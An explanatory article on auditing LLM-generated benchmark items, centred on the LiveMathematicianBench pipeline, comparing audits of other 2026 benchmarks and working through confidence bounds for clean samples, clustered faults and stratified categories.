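# Spot-check audits of LLM-generated benchmark items: what a stratified sample can and cannot establish

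## How language models build benchmark items

A benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Many benchmarks now come from pipelines, which are chains of programs that use large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to extract material from documents, sort it and write the questions. A pipeline can produce more questions than anyone has time to read closely, so its builders often have people review a small sample from each category.

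An item consists of a question, its answer options and its key, which is the answer that earns the point. The wrong options in a multiple-choice item are called distractors. Suppose the question is which statement about n³ − n is the strongest that holds for every integer n, and the options are that it is divisible by 3, by 4, by 6, by 9 or by 12. The key is divisibility by 6. Divisibility by 4, by 9 and by 12 all fail at n = 2, where n³ − n equals 6. Divisibility by 3 holds for every n, and it counts as wrong only because the question calls for the strongest statement. Divisibility by 6 is stronger because every multiple of 6 is also a multiple of 3.

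An item's answer key may be wrong, two of its options may be correct, or its question may leave out a definition needed to solve it. A model that reasons correctly about such an item can still be marked wrong.

### Why builders automate the work

One reason to build benchmark items with language models is to reduce expert labour. He, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare their *LiveMathematicianBench* pipeline with two mathematics benchmarks that experts wrote by hand. They consider First Proof's ten problems too few for a comprehensive evaluation. FrontierMath is larger, but each problem took a great deal of expert labour to write, which limits how far the method can scale.

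The other reason is freshness. Language models train on large amounts of web text, and if that text included a question and its answer, a model may recall the answer without working it out. Researchers call this contamination. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, presented at ICML in 2025, introduced a test set that an automatic pipeline builds from dated posts on a competition mathematics forum. Models did markedly worse on the newer problems. This suggests that they had seen some of the older ones in training, although the decline could also occur if the newer problems happened to be harder. A pipeline can produce a new batch every month, which would be difficult for a panel of experts.

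Items written by experts can contain errors too. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites a 2026 review by the research group Epoch AI, which found errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's 350 problems, then revised 135 of them and removed 12.

### The seven stages of LiveMathematicianBench

A team from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and the University of Amsterdam released LiveMathematicianBench in April 2026. The benchmark turns theorems from new mathematics papers into five-option multiple-choice items. Its pipeline has seven stages, and each can introduce its own faults.

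A program first searches arXiv, where mathematicians post papers, usually before peer review, for mathematics papers from a target month. It widens the date range until it has enough papers, then stores each one's identifier, links and title. The builders choose months after the tested models' training cutoffs and call the resulting items free of contamination "by construction". That can only hold relative to a given model, because the released items come from papers of November 2025 to February 2026, and a model with a later cutoff may well have been trained on them.

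The second stage, source extraction, downloads the files used to typeset each paper. A paper may consist of several files that include one another, so the program joins them in their logical order into a single text and removes the authors' comments. If a file is missing, its definitions are lost, and the later stages cannot recover them.

The third stage, theorem extraction and classification, is the most intricate. A rule-based program first searches only the introduction for the paper's main theorem, because mathematicians conventionally state their main result there. It takes a block that the authors marked as a theorem in the standard way or, if there is none, another theorem-like block. If this fails, for example because the paper has no section headed "Introduction", a language model reads a longer stretch of the paper and is instructed to return at most one main claim. The program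 then expands the authors' abbreviations and replaces each cross-reference with the text it points to.

A theorem usually makes no sense outside its paper, so the pipeline also recovers context in two passes. The first pass scores the paragraphs before the theorem on the words they share with it, cues such as "let" and "denote", how much mathematics they contain, and how close they are to the theorem. It always keeps the two blocks immediately before the theorem. The second pass searches the whole paper for definitions of the theorem's key terms. The pipeline then trims the result to fit a length limit.

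A weakness of the rule about introductions is that authors also quote other people's theorems there. One of the thirteen sample items that He and colleagues print is based on a theorem that its 2025 source paper attributes to Nešetřil and Rödl (1976). The proof outline printed beside it is for a different theorem, which is original to the source paper.

Next, in the same stage, a language model condenses each paper's argument into a proof sketch, a short account of the strategy without the technical detail. Some introductions contain little to condense. In the sketch for one example theorem, about families of groups, the model notes that the text promises "several new ideas" but outlines no steps.

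A classifier, also a language model, then assigns the theorem to one or more of thirteen categories according to its logical form. The simple ones are implication (A implies B), equivalence (A holds exactly when B does), existence, uniqueness, nonexistence and universal statements. Two combine "for every" with "there exists", one in each order. The others cover inequalities, limiting behaviour, classifications, algorithms, and statements that a system of axioms can neither prove nor refute. The label determines which instructions are used to write the question, but choosing it is often a judgment call. For instance, the theorem given as an example of equivalence states a lower bound on an area and when equality occurs, so it could equally be classed as an inequality.

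In the fourth stage, a language model writes the item, beginning with the stem (the question without its options) and the key. Each category has its own prompt. For an equivalence, the stem presents one side and asks which statement is equivalent to it. For an implication, the stem states all the assumptions and asks for the strongest conclusion that follows. Without the word "strongest", the item would have many correct answers, since any theorem has endless weaker consequences that are also true. Automatic checks reject stems with giveaway phrases, and a repair pass adds missing definitions from the recovered context.

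The model then writes four distractors using the theorem, the sketch, the stem and the key. It may alter a constant, drop a condition, claim more than the theorem proves, or swap in a related but different notion. The sketch shows which details the proof depends on, and the builders want the false options to change exactly those. The project page, *LiveMathematicianBench* (2026), describes the resulting choices as one correct, one weaker but true, and three false.

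For some items, the pipeline also replaces the correct statement with a sentence to the effect that one of the remaining options is correct, but that a stronger result is provable. The replacement, called the meta-option, becomes the key. In the divisibility example, the pipeline would remove "divisible by 6" and keep "divisible by 3". A solver who tests the options one at a time finds that divisibility by 3 holds and is tempted to stop there. To answer correctly, the solver has to notice that a stronger result is provable, although no option states it. He and colleagues introduced the meta-option to keep solvers from finding the key by substituting each option into the question and checking which one fits.

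At this stage, a distractor meant to be false can turn out to be true. Suppose the model had written "divisible by both 2 and 3" as one of the false options. This means the same as "divisible by 6", so the ordinary version of the item would have two right answers. In the meta-option version, the supposedly false option would be the strongest statement that could be proved.

Before an item moves on, the pipeline scores it from 0 to 8, with up to two points for each of four criteria: the wording does not leak the answer, the key is not trivially true, the distractors make the answer hard to guess, and the distractors are plausible, precise and varied. The pipeline discards low-scoring items, using a threshold of 5. The rubric does not check whether the key agrees with the theorem.

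The fifth stage is the stem-only filter. One model writes a free answer to the stem without seeing the options, and a second model judges whether that answer matches the key. If it does, the filter discards the item, because a solver could have answered it without weighing the options. The filter's accuracy depends on how well the second model judges whether two mathematical statements agree. It also fails on meta-option items if the second model compares the free answer with the wording of the meta-option, because no answer will match and the filter will let every such item through.

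Hardness calibration, the sixth stage, keeps items that a strong model gets wrong. For each theorem, the pipeline holds two versions of the item, the original and one with new distractors. A frontier model attempts both at moderate reasoning effort. The pipeline keeps the version with the highest rubric score among those the model failed, and drops the theorem if the model solved both. This stage can also keep an item with a wrong key, because the pipeline counts the model's correct answer as a failure.

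In the last stage, evaluation, the scoring program first shuffles the options into an order that stays the same across runs, because the pipeline stores every key as option A. It prompts the model to reason step by step and put its final letter in a box, then reads the last boxed letter. If the model boxed nothing, the program accepts a one-letter response or, failing that, the last capital letter from A to E that stands alone in the text. An unboxed response that ends by mentioning a set named E would therefore be scored as option E. A second evaluation mode gives the model the proof sketch as a hint, but the builders had the budget to run it only on the models that had done best without one.

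### The released set

The items that pass the filters form the released set, which the builders publish and use for scoring. It contains 177 items, each from a different theorem. Implications and universal statements are the most common, followed by existence results and inequalities. Several of the thirteen categories have fewer than ten examples.

Of the 177 items, 92 have ordinary options and 85 have the meta-option as the correct answer. The published scores imply this split. Google's Gemini-3.1-pro-preview got 43.5 percent of all items right, 67.4 percent of the ordinary ones and 17.6 percent of the meta-option ones. The only division of the 177 items that fits all three percentages is 92 and 85, with 62 and 15 correct answers, or 77 in total. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort fit the same division, with 48 ordinary items and 26 meta-option items correct.

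Other researchers have since adopted the set. *WikiSkill* (2026) divides it into parts of 35, 18 and 124 items. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) counts 53 items with the meta-option and 71 without in a test portion of 124. A score reported on "LiveMathematicianBench" may therefore cover only part of the set, with a somewhat different mix of the two formats than the full set.

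### Filters, spot checks and full reviews

Builders can check a pipeline's output in three quite different ways, but published descriptions tend to call them all quality control without distinguishing them.

An automatic filter is a rule or model that the pipeline applies to every candidate item. The rubric, the stem-only filter and the hardness calibration are all automatic filters. They take little effort to run, but each tests only the property it was designed to test, so an item can pass all three and still have a false key.

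In a spot check, people read a sample of the outputs, usually a fixed number from each stratum (a group such as one theorem category) so that rare kinds of output are included. Readers can notice faults that nobody thought to write a filter for. But they can only infer the quality of the outputs they did not read, and the strength of that inference depends on how many outputs they read and how they chose them.

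In a full review, people read every item in a set. This removes the sampling problem, but reviewers may still overlook faults, particularly in fields of mathematics outside their own.

LiveMathematicianBench went through all three, with a full review of the 177 released items and spot checks of about ten cases per category on intermediate outputs. Intermediate outputs are whatever the pipeline produces before the final item, such as an extracted theorem or a proof sketch. Someone who downloads the benchmark sees only the items that came through this process. What can that reader conclude about how many items could still be faulty, and about whether the checks would have caught the kind of fault that changes a score?

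## What builders sample and what reviewers are asked

What an audit can establish depends on how the builders set it up. Here, an audit is any human review of a pipeline's output, whether it covers a sample or everything. The builders choose which set of outputs to draw from, what counts as one case, what a case must satisfy to pass, who judges it, and what to do with a case that fails. If two audits differ in these choices, a 95 percent pass rate can mean quite different things in each.

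The divisibility item lists "divisible by both 2 and 3" among its supposedly false options. An audit would record this as one fault in five if it counts options, or one in one if it counts items. A reviewer asked only whether the key matches the source theorem would record no fault, because the key is still "divisible by 6". If a reviewer caught the extra right answer and the builders deleted the item, the audit would report a fault that is not in the released benchmark.

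An audit result describes only the set of outputs that reviewers sampled from. A sample of theorems taken right after extraction can show how well extraction worked, but many of those theorems never become released items.

### The two reviews of LiveMathematicianBench

In an appendix, He and colleagues describe their reviews in one paragraph, followed by a worked example. People reviewed all 177 released items for four properties: theorem fidelity, self-containedness, answer uniqueness and distractor quality. The appendix does not define these, but they presumably mean that the item agrees with its source theorem, a solver can understand the question without the paper, exactly one option is correct, and the other options are wrong but plausible.

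People also reviewed samples of four intermediate outputs: the extracted theorem, the category label, the proof sketch and the generated question. They took about ten cases from each of thirteen logical categories, which makes about 130 cases per output and about 520 judgements in all. These probably cover fewer distinct theorems, because a theorem can belong to several categories and reviewers could draw it more than once. He and colleagues also do not say whether they followed the same theorems through all four outputs or drew new ones each time. Following the same theorems would show where a fault first entered, while drawing new ones would cover more papers.

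Taking an equal number of items from each category helps reviewers catch a bad writing prompt for a rare category, which would hardly show up in a plain random sample. But this method leaves out papers from which the pipeline extracted nothing, because the classifier assigns categories only after extraction. A reviewer who reads ten theorems labelled "uniqueness" can also see which ones don't belong there, but not which uniqueness theorems the classifier put in other categories.

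He and colleagues report no results from either review, including how many passes or failures there were for any property or output. The appendix also omits how many people took part, which fields they work in, whether two people ever judged the same case, how the ten cases were picked, and what happened to failures. The only detail about personnel is that a research-level mathematician wrote the pipeline's prompts. All 177 items may have passed as generated, or the reviewers may have rewritten, say, thirty of them, or rejected some and kept 177. This matters to users because reviewers who find many faults have probably missed a few.

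The paper's main text states that human validation took place at every stage, but the appendix mentions no human check of source extraction or of the stem-only filter. The four sampled outputs it describes come from the third and fourth of the pipeline's seven stages, and the review of released items comes after the sixth.

### What each judgement takes

To check an extracted theorem, a reviewer compares it with the original in the paper, including the assumptions, the order of "for every" and "there exists", the constants, and any expanded abbreviations and cross-references. This takes care, but a mathematician can do most of it without following the proof. It is harder if the reviewer must also judge whether the pipeline took the right theorem. The Nešetřil–Rödl result that the pipeline took from another paper's introduction could be a perfect copy of the text there, so only a reviewer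 who checks whose theorem it is will fail it.

Whether a statement is self-contained depends on what the reader may be expected to know. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) specifies this explicitly. The benchmark takes lemmas, the auxiliary results that mathematicians prove on the way to a theorem, from new papers and asks models to prove them. It requires a definition for anything specific to the source paper, but not for undergraduate notions such as continuity and vector spaces. One example, "If F is reciprocal, then G and H are even", can't be understood without the source paper's definitions. That paper defines F as reciprocal when F(x) = F(1/x) for every positive x, and sets G(t) = F(eᵗ) and H(t) = G(t) + 1. With those definitions, a student can prove the lemma in a line, because changing t to −t turns eᵗ into its reciprocal, which leaves the value of F unchanged.

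He et al. do not state such a line. One item they print calls a symbol "the differential under consideration" without defining it. A specialist might recognise the notation and pass the item, while a mathematician from a neighbouring field might fail it, and both would be applying the criterion as written.

Judging a category label takes much less knowledge, since only the logical form of the sentence matters. But one theorem can have several forms, like the area bound that could count as an equivalence or an inequality. Similarly, "every multiple of 4 is even" is a universal statement and "if a number is a multiple of 4, it is even" is an implication, but they state the same fact.

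Reviewers therefore need a rule for such cases, and the paper is inconsistent about what a correct label is. In one place it assigns each theorem to one of thirteen types, and in another it allows several labels per theorem. The reviewer has to decide whether the label is the best one if only one is allowed, or whether a missing label counts as a failure if several are. The same labels could get a high pass rate under one rule and a mediocre one under the other. A wrong label does limited damage. It may send the theorem to a less suitable prompt, and it distorts the scores by category, but the item's key can still be right.

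A proof sketch takes longer to judge than a label, because the reviewer has to read at least the part of the paper that explains the argument. "Proof-sketch quality" is also the vaguest of the criteria. A sketch can be accurate and still useless, like the one for the theorem about families of groups.

The generated question is the hardest of the four to check. The reviewer has to confirm that the stem includes every assumption of the theorem and that the key states its full conclusion, then examine each distractor. For the weaker but true option, the reviewer checks that it follows from the theorem but does not imply it.

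The source theorem, however, often does not establish that the three false options are false. A proof that 6 always divides n³ − n also shows that 3 always does, but not that 12 sometimes doesn't. To show that, the reviewer needs a further fact, such as the value 6 at n = 2. This counterexample takes seconds to find, but finding one for an option that slightly strengthens a new theorem in number theory could be a research problem.

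He and colleagues give reviewers some help with this by prompting the model to attach a note to each distractor, naming the detail it changed and the kind of change. A worked example in the appendix shows how they use these notes. The item is about cubic fields, which are number systems built from the roots of cubic equations, and one supposedly false option removes a small correction term, ε, from an exponent in the theorem. He and colleagues reject this option, arguing that the ε comes from deep conjectures and cannot be removed. That is a good reason to think nobody can prove the option today, but it does not show that the option is false, and the question asks for the strongest statement that holds.

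For items with the meta-option, the reviewer also has to confirm both halves of the key. If the original theorem is true and stronger than the weaker option, the reviewer can easily confirm that a stronger result can be proven. The claim that one of the remaining options is correct depends, as before, on the other three being false.

A reviewer might judge a label in under a minute and an extracted theorem in perhaps 15 minutes, while a distractor could take a day. He et al. sampled about ten items per category for all of these tasks and do not report how long reviewers spent.

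### How other builders audited their items

Other benchmarks published in 2026 are documented more fully. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether misleading text makes a model change an answer it otherwise gets right. One candidate item is a question about Nebraska's minimum wage on January 1, 1997, which was $4.25. It comes with three short passages: one gives the correct figure, one correctly gives $5.15 for 1998, and one falsely gives $5.15 for 1997.

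*Re²Math* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a published proof just before it cites an outside result and asks the model to find a theorem in the literature that fills the gap. *AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) asks multiple-choice questions with four options about computer science papers. The model can answer these questions by following citations from one paper to the next.

| Benchmark | Cases reviewed | Reviewers | Result | What happened to failures |
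|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMathematicianBench, He and colleagues | About 10 per category for each of four intermediate outputs, and all 177 released items | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Re²Math, Lyu and colleagues | 120 instances that had survived curation | One for all cases | 81.7 to 100 percent passed, depending on the criterion | Reported and left in |
| MisleadQA, Wang and colleagues | 150 of 959 released items | Two of six for each case | 149 passed | Reported and left in |
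| AgentHop, Park and colleagues | All 1,078 remaining candidates | One of seven for each case | 962 passed, 116 flagged | 35 removed, 81 kept |
| LemmaBench, Peyronnet and colleagues | Lemmas that a judge model had passed, number not reported | Mathematicians, number per case not reported | 75.5 to 96.5 percent confirmed as self-contained | Builders used the results to choose pipeline settings |

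#### The sets

MisleadQA's sample is the best documented of these. Wang and colleagues fixed it before review began, using a hashing rule to pick the items so that nobody could favour the easy ones. Reviewers read 15 of the 200 items in each of the two strata built from official minimum-wage records, but 50 of the 192 items built from Wikipedia passages. Sampling the wage items more lightly makes sense because two screening models had earlier found nothing wrong with any of them.

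The screening also removed many of the problems a later reviewer might have caught. The two models checked 1,100 candidates and flagged 266 between them. A human then reviewed these, excluded 64 and marked others for revision. Wang and colleagues withheld the items that still needed work.

The audit left out one part of the release, a supplement of 25 items whose passages differ in some condition, such as whether a release date refers to a film's digital version or its disc. Screening had removed 75 of the supplement's 100 candidates. The auditors therefore sampled every type of item except the one that fared worst in screening, though Wang and colleagues do analyse those 25 items separately.

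The Re²Math audit covers 120 cases, which Lyu and colleagues call a fixed subset of the retained instances. They do not describe how they chose it. The release contains 860 instances, and the published scores come from a test set of 200 of these. Lyu and colleagues selected those 200 for quality, so the audit's failure rates may not apply to them.

#### Cases and criteria

Re²Math's single annotator judged each instance on six criteria. All 120 instances passed three of them: the stored text is the right part of the proof, the reference theorem is enough to fill the gap, and the gap needs an outside source. The details of the cited source were correct in 116 instances, and the citation supplied a tool for the proof, rather than background or comparison, in 110.

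The lowest figure, 98 of 120 (81.7 percent), is for the anchor, a short hint about the kind of theorem needed. The anchor must not contain a title, an author's name or anything else that identifies the source, but 22 of the anchors did. The models never see the anchor in the main test, so these leaks cannot have raised the headline scores. They could affect the secondary tests that use it.

Lyu and colleagues do not report the share of instances that passed all six criteria, and the six separate rates are not enough to calculate it exactly. The counts put it between 70 and 82 percent, from 84 instances if none failed more than one criterion to 98 if the failures overlapped as much as possible. MisleadQA used the strict rule, under which an item passes only if both reviewers answer yes to all three questions about it, and 149 of 150 items still passed.

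MisleadQA's review criteria are easier to meet, though. Reviewers checked that the correct passage supports the right answer, that the true but irrelevant passage differs in exactly one respect, such as the year, and that the false passage changes only the answer. They took the source facts as given and did not fully assess the remaining wrong options. Most of this work involves comparing short passages, which a careful reader can do without knowing the subject. The 99.3 percent figure is good evidence that the passages follow the intended design, but it measures a different kind of correctness from a figure for research mathematics, so the two are not directly comparable.

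LemmaBench shows why counts matter. Peyronnet and colleagues write that experts reviewed "a significant proportion" of the lemmas, but they report the results only as percentages. The experts confirmed 96.5 percent of the lemmas that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had extracted with the full text in view and then passed as self-contained. The paper also gives counts for what appear to be the same lemmas, 254 in all. Human inspection confirmed all 183 that OpenAI's GPT-5 accepted as self-contained, and found that 17 of the 71 it rejected were self-contained too. By that count, 200 of the 254 lemmas, or 79 percent, were self-contained. The experts may have read only some of the lemmas for the higher figure, or applied a looser standard, but a reader cannot tell without knowing how many lemmas that figure is based on.

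#### The reviewers

Using two reviewers per case costs twice as much as using one, but the second can catch a fault the first misses. The MisleadQA audit confirmed one fault, in an item whose question named Jamie Elliott while the passages named James Harry Elliott, possibly a different person. One reviewer objected to the item, the other passed it, and a third confirmed the problem. If Wang and colleagues had assigned only one of the first two reviewers to it, chosen at random, they would have had an even chance of reporting a perfect score.

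Park and colleagues, by contrast, chose to have one person read each candidate rather than have two people read half of them. They acknowledge that they therefore have no measure of agreement. Their seven auditors were volunteers, all computer science graduate students from their own research group. The auditors received a half-hour briefing and were told to spend no more than three minutes on each candidate. The median was 88 seconds. Excluding reviews of over five minutes, which Park and colleagues treated as interruptions, the work took about 27 hours, or some four hours per person.

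In 88 seconds, an auditor had to judge whether the question was clear, whether the cited papers supported the answer, and whether the labels naming the relevant sections were right. That is too little time to read two research papers, so the auditors relied on a guide that GPT-5.4 had prepared for each candidate. To make the guide, GPT-5.4 split the answer into separate claims, checked each one against the papers, and named the sections to look at. GPT-5.4 had also written the questions. If it misread a paper when writing a question, it could misread the paper the same way when preparing the guide, and an auditor in a hurry would have little reason to suspect an error.

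Auditors were told to flag any candidate that needed more than three minutes to check, so some of the 116 flagged candidates may only have been slow to check.

#### What happened to failures

AgentHop's lead author reviewed the 116 flagged candidates, removed 35 and kept the other 81 with the flag recorded. The failure rate is 10.8 percent if every flagged candidate counts as a failure and 3.2 percent if only the removed ones do, so the difference depends on one person's judgement. Twelve of the 35 had missing or garbled sections in their source text, which the automatic checks had not caught. Only one was removed because a second option was also defensible, but an earlier filter had dropped 434 candidates on which three models, given the relevant papers, could not agree on the intended answer.

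For MisleadQA and Re²Math, the builders reported the failures but left the benchmarks unchanged. This was reasonable because they had already run every model on a frozen version, and removing items would have meant a new version with new scores. It also makes their pass rates easier to interpret, because people still download the same set that the auditors sampled. Once builders repair or delete the faulty items that auditors found, the published pass rate describes only the old version, and the new one should be somewhat better.

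Peyronnet and colleagues also used their results to decide how to run the pipeline. The experts' verdicts supported giving the model the full text of the paper rather than selected passages, and led to the choice of GPT-5 as the main extractor. This is a sensible use of an audit, but the results become less informative as the pipeline changes. Peyronnet and colleagues consider a new human evaluation necessary mainly when the judge model changes. For the April 2026 batch, they replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, both as extractor and as the strictest judge of proofs, and had not yet published new human scores for the proofs. For any benchmark that grows month by month, including LiveMathematicianBench, a review of one batch is weak evidence about the next if the builders have changed the model or the prompts in between.

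## What a sample says about the error rate

A category could still contain many faulty theorems even if a reviewer reads ten theorems extracted from it and finds nothing wrong. If the category's error rate is 10 percent, each theorem the reviewer draws has a 90 percent chance of being sound, so the chance that all ten are sound is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the highest error rate at which a clean sample is still reasonably likely.

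### The bound from a clean sample

Call the true error rate p and the number of cases n. The chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper confidence bound, U, is the error rate at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten cases, the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741, so U is 1 − 0.741, or 25.9 percent. If more than 25.9 percent of the outputs were faulty, a clean sample of ten would occur less than one time in twenty.

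The 95 percent confidence level means that, over many audits, the bound is at or above the true error rate at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this category has an error rate below 25.9 percent, which also depends on how often the pipeline produces bad categories.

| Clean cases | Upper bound on the error rate | Chance of a clean sample if the true rate is 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
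| 10 | 25.9% | 90% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 130 | 2.3% | 27% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

For samples of about 30 or more, dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same bound. Halving the bound therefore takes about twice as many cases, so demonstrating a low error rate requires a large sample. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the formula for software that reads invoices and bank statements. An auditor would need to check about 2,995 critical fields and find no errors to show that such software gets fewer than one in a thousand wrong.

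The LiveMathematicianBench spot check covered ten extracted theorems per category. Even if all of them had passed, He and colleagues could have claimed only that the error rate in any one category was at most 25.9 percent. For all thirteen categories together, with about 130 cases, the limit would be 2.3 percent, provided the categories are about equally large.

Resampling can make a clean sample look more conclusive than it is. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 clinical cases to see whether the piece of evidence a model had ranked first was relevant to the diagnosis. It was relevant in all 100, and the paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 100 to 100 percent. That interval comes from resampling, which draws new samples at random from the cases already checked and measures how much the result varies. Because those cases contain no failures, every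 new sample is perfect too, and the interval has no width. The exact formula still allows an error rate of up to 3.0 percent.

When a sample contains faults, the upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which that many faults or fewer would turn up 5 percent of the time. One fault in ten cases gives a bound of 39.4 percent, and four in ten give about 70 percent. Larger samples give tighter bounds. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used a language model to select and code 14,767 papers that introduce or update benchmarks. Wang then checked a random sample of 100, stratified by year, and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection. If we treat this as a simple random sample, the bound is 4.7 percent, or nearly 700 papers. This bound applies only to whether papers belonged in the collection. The labels that the model gave each paper could be much less accurate, as Wang points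 out.

The n in the formula must also count only the cases in which the fault could have occurred. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), a model judged whether answers were correct, and two people checked 60 of its verdicts and found no wrong answers that it had accepted. The model had accepted only 16 of the 60 answers, so n is 16, and the upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers is 17.1 percent. Using n = 60 would incorrectly lower the bound to 4.9 percent.

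### When the bound holds

Multiplying the same probability n times is correct only if the auditors pick cases at random, a fault in one case does not make a fault in another more likely, and the reviewers recognise every fault.

Random selection uses a chance procedure, such as a random number generator applied to a complete list of outputs. A person who picks "typical" theorems may well avoid the long ones with many definitions, where extraction is more likely to go wrong. He et al. do not say whether they drew at random. Even a random draw misses any outputs that are not on the list. The sample of 60 verdicts came from those available at the time, and nobody redrew it after more came in, so the later verdicts could not be selected.

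Some auditors search for failures, choosing each case based on earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that developers often test just 10 to 50 cases this way. Such a sample contains too many hard cases to estimate the average error rate, but it can show that the system fails more often than a chosen threshold allows on some group of cases. In their method, the auditor in effect bets against groups that look suspicious, and the winnings grow when the system's failures exceed the threshold. Large enough winnings are valid evidence of such a group no matter how the auditor chose the cases or when the auditor stopped. The method sometimes needed only 20 cases to find this evidence.

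#### Several items from one paper

Faults tend to cluster. Suppose a pipeline writes five items from each paper, and reviewers read 130 items from 26 papers. If a missing file of definitions spoils all five items from a paper, the reviewers have checked only 26 independent cases. If they find no faults, the upper bound on the error rate is then 10.9 percent, rather than the 2.3 percent that 130 independent items would give.

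Usually the dependence is only partial. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per paper and ρ is the correlation between faults in the same paper. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 130 items give about as much information as 43 independent ones, and the bound is approximately 6.7 percent. An auditor rarely knows ρ, so it is safest to sample papers and take one item from each. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) gives similar advice for other kinds of data, such as sampling whole images rather than the individual objects marked in them.

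LiveMathematicianBench largely avoids this problem, because its pipeline takes at most one main theorem from each paper. But if some theorems appeared under several labels and the 130 cases covered only 90 different theorems, the bound would be 3.3 percent. The roughly 520 judgements across the four types of output are also not independent, because a garbled theorem will probably lead to a garbled proof sketch and question.

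#### Small categories

The formula also treats the number of outputs as infinite. A reviewer who reads ten outputs from a category of 50 has checked a fifth of them, so the bound should be tighter.

To calculate it, suppose that D of the 50 outputs are faulty. The first faulty output has a 40 in 50 chance of being among the 40 the reviewer did not read. If it is, the second has a 39 in 49 chance, and so on. Multiplying D such fractions gives the chance of a clean sample. That chance is 6.2 percent for 11 faulty outputs and 4.6 percent for 12. The bound is therefore 11 in 50, or 22 percent, compared with 25.9 percent from the simple formula. For a category of 20, the bound is 3 in 20, or 15 percent.

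This finite-population correction matters less when the sample is a small part of the set. If reviewers check 130 of 1,000 cases and find no errors, the correction lowers the upper bound on the error rate only from 2.3 to 2.1 percent. Klie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that reviewers can skip the correction when they read less than a tenth of the set.

The correction applies only to outputs that already exist. A builder who wants to predict how the pipeline will do on next month's papers should leave it out, because no reviewer has read any of those outputs.

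### Equal numbers from unequal categories

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,250 outputs in three categories, and reviewers read ten from each.

| Outputs in the category | Faults in the ten reviewed | Estimated faults in the category |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 | 20 |
| 50 | 4 | 20 |
| All 1,250 | 5 in 30, or 16.7% | 40, or 3.2% |

The reviewers found five faults in 30 cases, or 16.7 percent. That rate is a poor estimate for the whole set because a third of the cases came from a category with only 4 percent of the outputs. The weighted estimate multiplies each category's observed error rate by its number of outputs, adds the results and divides by the total number of outputs. This gives an estimated 40 faults in 1,250 outputs, or 3.2 percent.

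Sampling equal numbers from each category makes faults in the smallest category easier to detect. A simple random sample of 30 from the whole set would contain one or two outputs from that category on average, and none 29 percent of the time. With ten from each category, the reviewers saw four faults in the smallest, which is enough to suspect that its writing prompt is broken.

The sample gives only an imprecise estimate of the error rate for the whole set. The largest category has four-fifths of the outputs, but only ten of them were sampled. Finding no faults in those ten is compatible with as many as 257 faults among the category's 1,000 outputs, so the overall error rate could exceed 20 percent. The usual formula for the margin of error understates this uncertainty because it treats a category with no observed faults as having none. It would put the upper limit at only about 6 percent.

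Even if all 30 cases had been clean, the bound on the overall rate would be about 21 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for 30 clean cases drawn at random from the whole set. This is why the 2.3 percent for LiveMathematicianBench depends on the categories being equally large, and among the released items they are far from equal. He and colleagues do not give the category sizes for the intermediate outputs, so a reader cannot calculate the weighted bound. A sensible compromise would be to review a minimum number of items from every category and allocate the remaining reviews in proportion to category size.

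*CausalVerify* (2026) shows how much weighting can change a result. It tests how well models carry out causal analyses, partly using 259 real papers whose reference labels came from a vote among four language models. One annotator classified the method used in 30 of these papers without seeing the votes, and agreed with the reference label for 18 (60 percent). The models had largely disagreed on 21 of those 30 papers (70 percent), but on only 116 of the full 259 (45 percent).

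The annotator agreed with all nine labels that at least three models had agreed on, and with nine of the other 21. Weighting these two rates by the number of papers in each group raises the estimated agreement rate to about 74 percent. *CausalVerify* describes the sample as a stress test and does not present it as representative. The weighted estimate is uncertain because nine papers represent a group of 143, and finding no errors in nine papers is compatible with an error rate of more than a quarter in that group.

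A correctly weighted average can hide large differences between categories. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing or uses drugs. People had annotated 81 notes for each of 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's output matched the human annotations 88 percent of the time overall, but the match rate ranged from 58 to 100 percent across categories.

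Ten cases from each category would almost certainly reveal at least one disagreement in the worst category, because the chance of finding none there is only 0.4 percent. Ten comparisons drawn at random from all 2,268 would have only about a 30 percent chance of including that category at all. The category with perfect agreement had 81 cases, and that result is still compatible with a disagreement rate of 3.6 percent in similar notes.

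The spread can be even wider. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 91.5 percent across 157 questions about patient records. The model always answered 61 of the questions correctly, but it answered one correctly 12 percent of the time. Questions about the timing of events were the hardest type, averaging 62 percent accuracy.

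### Thirteen bounds at once

Ten cases with no errors give a 95 percent upper bound of 25.9 percent on the error rate for one category. Confidence that none of the thirteen categories exceeds 25.9 percent is lower, because each bound may be too low 5 percent of the time. If these failures are independent, the chance that all thirteen bounds hold could be as low as 0.95^13, or 51 percent.

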